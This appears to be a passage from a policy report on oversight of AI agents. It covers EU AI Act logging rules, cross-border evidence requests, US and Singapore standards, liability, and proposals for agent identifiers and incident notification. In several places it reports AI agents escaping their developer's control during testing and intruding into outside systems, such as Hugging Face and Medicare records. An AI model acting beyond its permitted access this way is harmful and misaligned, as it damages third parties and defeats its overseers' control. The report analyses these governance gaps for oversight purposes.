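- Nobody can see whether a group of agents on the open internet is gaining unusual influence. A marketplace can map which of its members' agents affect which others, but no platform sits between strangers.
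- Some harms have no main culprit. If thousands of shopping agents abandon an energy company after a small price change, each may have made a reasonable choice, and anyone harmed by the stampede has nobody to sue.

A government could close some of these gaps alone, for example by funding an issuer of identities or protecting companies that halt together. But it couldn't force someone running an agent on a private computer abroad to obtain an identity. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they warn that shared infrastructure is cheaper to build now than after many agents are operating without it.

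### What the EU requires companies to log

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent usually counts as an ordinary AI system, and the Act's stricter duties apply only if the system is high-risk. High-risk systems are either AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, or AI used in certain areas. The law firm Arthur Cox lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Travel isn't among them, so the flight-booking assistant would probably have no logging duty under the Act.

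Three articles contain the logging duties:

- Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice risks and major unplanned changes, and monitor the system in use.
- Article 19, reproduced by activeMind.legal, applies to the provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must keep the logs for at least six months.
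- The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organization that uses the system. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must also immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

Article 12 specifies minimum records, such as the start and end of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Providers of other high-risk systems have more freedom to decide which events to record.

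None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27, according to Cooley, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The rules for regulated products now start on August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

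### Why these logs wouldn't form a joint record

Suppose a French employer uses an agent to rank job applicants, and this agent asks another company's agent to verify each applicant's degree. The second agent wrongly reports that one applicant never graduated, and the employer rejects her.

Employment is on the list, so the employer and the ranking agent's developer would have to keep that agent's logs. The verification company might have no such duty if its agent isn't high-risk by itself. The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat linked components that jointly influence a high-risk decision as one system, so the duty might also reach the verification company's agent. But Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that the draft still misses risks that arise between separately controlled agents when no combination of them serves a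 listed purpose.

Even if both companies had to keep logs, each would keep only those under its own control. None of the three articles requires the companies to use a shared trace identifier or give each other their logs. If the applicant complained after seven months, one company might have deleted its logs while the other still had them.

Incident reports would also be split between authorities. Nugteren explains that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Each developer or provider describes what its own logs show, so no authority gets a complete account of how the agents interacted. Article 26 also doesn't tell a deployer to notify an outside company harmed by its agent.

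Surapani and colleagues find that US guidance has the same weakness as the EU Act, because both assume an audit of one application. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* adds that typical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls can miss failures in how people and AI systems divide up work. In the example, the employer's log might show the second agent's answer but not that a recruiter assumed somebody had double-checked it.

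Joining the logs would help, but an investigator might still struggle to interpret them. Nugteren cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5 percent of the time, and the exact step only 14.2 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but the methods tested had complete logs.

Nugteren wants the EU to develop standards for agent identifiers and logging across companies, and to let the AI Office coordinate joint investigations. The postponement leaves time to test both. Companies could now make a complete inventory of everything an agent can do outside their own systems, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests. They would then at least know which outside exchanges to log.

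### Voluntary guidance in the United States and Singapore

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing standards, including OAuth, could identify agents, limit their access and link their actions to people.

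The project would start with agents inside companies, where the company can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources to a possible later stage. The first results may therefore help a booking agency manage its own agent, but not decide whether to trust an agent from outside.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session held on November 10, reports that the proposal received more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, where it will release material in stages instead of holding one fixed comment period. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".

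NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on the comments, warns that people often share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard for a service to tell the person from the agent. It also warns that people who are asked for approval too often learn to click "allow" without reading. Legally requiring human approval for every agent action could therefore make approvals less meaningful.

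The project's main product will be a practice guide, which companies can ignore without penalty. It could still become influential if government agencies or large companies required it in their contracts, much as Gmail pushed bulk senders to authenticate their mail. A common guide could also reduce a problem that Reid and colleagues describe, in which the big suppliers of agents adopt incompatible standards and their customers can't easily work together.

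Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary too. It calls on companies to make their agents' actions traceable and auditable and, as Nugteren notes, warns that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. Companies that follow it should have better records of their own agents, but it doesn't give outside investigators a right to see those records.

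### Incident rules in China and Australia

China's binding rules on networks and data also apply when the software involved is an agent. Since November 2025, network operators there have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, usually within four hours. The government therefore learns of an incident quickly, but a harmed foreign company may not.

Australia's data breach law mainly covers organizations that hold personal information. It would have fit the Medicare breach poorly, because OpenAI was the source of the intrusion and there was no evidence that its agent had reached personal information. Australia's parliament later published documents about the breach. The government had already paid for a study of the underlying problem, which Reid and colleagues finished for the industry department on August 10, a month before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. Among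 the gaps they list, companies discover incidents internally and don't share what they learn.

### When the records are in another country

Suppose Australian police suspect the booking agency of defrauding thousands of travellers. The assistant's operator is in California, the agency is in Germany and the airline is in Japan. The police can order companies in Australia to produce records, but for the others they usually need mutual legal assistance:

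1. The police send a request through their own government.
2. The other country's government checks that the request meets the treaty and its own law.
3. A court or prosecutor there orders the company to hand over the records.
4. The records return through the two governments.

The European Commission has estimated that such requests take about ten months on average. If the agency deletes its logs after six months, they may be gone before the order arrives, so the police need to have them preserved early.

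The EU's e-Evidence rules, which have applied since August 18, 2026, are much faster. An authority in one participating EU country can send an order directly to a service provider's representative in another. The provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. The authority can also order the provider to preserve data for 60 days to allow time for a full request. These orders apply to any covered provider that offers services in the EU, even if it stores the data elsewhere.

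But the rules apply only to criminal cases, so a traveller who wants a refund can't use them. An authority can generally demand the contents of messages only for offenses with a maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions for some crimes, including certain cybercrimes. The rules also focus on data that communications, hosting and similar services hold for their users. An order might therefore reach the traveller's chat if the travel assistant stores it, but it might not reach an AI company's records of its own internal tests, like the ones that explained the July break-in.

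National laws can also conflict, so a company could be penalized in one country for withholding a record and in another for handing it over. US law generally bars American providers from giving the contents of users' communications directly to a foreign government unless the two countries have a special agreement. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements, so the Australian police might be able to request messages directly from the assistant's operator. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court order isn't enough by itself to justify sending personal data out of the EU. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without government approval.

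Data-protection law also limits what companies may keep. The GDPR allows them to hold personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose, and the AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. A company would find it hard to justify storing every traveller's conversations for years in case of a future dispute.

Signed receipts would reduce the need for foreign records. If the airline kept a copy of each order, signed by the agency, Japanese investigators could get that copy from the airline in their own country. They would still need Germany's help to find out why the agency placed the order.

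### Liability and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Liability can give operators a reason to monitor their agents while leaving the method up to them, but it works much better when victims can identify whose agent was responsible. Suppose monitoring costs an operator $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million break-in from 10 percent to 4 percent. It then prevents an average of 0.06 × $50 million = $3 million in damage a year, so an operator that always had to pay for the damage would save money by monitoring. But if victims could prove whose agent was responsible only a quarter of the time, monitoring would reduce the operator's payments by an average of just $750,000 a year, less than the $1 million it costs.

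On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing and safety practices. The case centers on the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) and considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

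Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every proven violation. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on $1,250 for each of hundreds of thousands of misleading communications.

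California also asks the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. These requests may matter more because a court order could require specific monitoring, which no existing standard can do.

The case also shows how much a state can learn by demanding records. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged the more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap is too large for outsiders to rely on voluntary disclosure alone.

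Liability can also discourage companies from looking for breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, and a company that feared lawsuits might not search. Courts and lawmakers can reduce this risk by treating an operator that promptly reports a breach more leniently than one that avoids looking or hides what it finds. Liability will still have little effect on an operator that has no money or that nobody can find.

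### Should identifiers and incident reports be mandatory?

Nugteren argues that agents should carry verifiable identifiers so that investigators can tell which agents took part in an incident. If the law required every airline to reject unsigned agents, no airline would lose customers to a competitor by doing so. Identifiers would also help expose Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could connect more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, roughly 88 agents per person.

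Flanagan's privacy objection is strong if the identifier names the principal and weaker if it names only the operator. But enforcing even an operator-only rule might require ordinary websites to make every visitor prove they are human, which would reduce anonymity for everybody.

Large platforms could also use the requirement against competitors, as Amazon might against Perplexity's shopping assistant. Small developers might need approval from companies they compete with. A law could reduce this risk by allowing many issuers and letting operators appeal a refusal, though a service could still reject identified agents for other reasons.

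Some operators will ignore the law. License plates are useful even though thieves steal them, but police can see that a car has no plate, while an agent without an identifier may look like an ordinary customer. A reputable operator can also break the rule by accident, as OpenAI's escaped agents show. These problems make a universal requirement hard to defend. A requirement limited to agents that use dedicated agent channels or seek access to sensitive records would be easier to enforce and would not affect ordinary browsing.

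The case for mandatory incident notification is stronger, because notification doesn't require anyone to track everyday traffic. Some laws already require reports, but the reports often go to a government office instead of the victim. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. A loss of control counts under that law only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't have qualified on that ground.

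A better rule would require an operator to tell the affected organization within, say, 72 hours of learning that its agent had entered that organization's systems without permission. The GDPR sets the same deadline for reporting data breaches to regulators. In the Medicare case, Services Australia would have heard almost four weeks sooner.

This duty also has a drawback, because operators might send thousands of trivial notices, as banks do with suspicious-activity reports. Limiting the duty to confirmed unauthorized access would reduce the number of notices, but operators could then delay confirming what they suspected. Regulators would need the power to inspect records for such delays.

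Operators that ignore the law wouldn't report anything, so Nugteren also wants users, researchers and civil society groups to be able to report suspected incidents to the AI Office. The three people at Parse who uncovered traces of the July attack could have used such a channel. A notification law in one large market could protect victims elsewhere if it required operators to notify every affected organization in any country.
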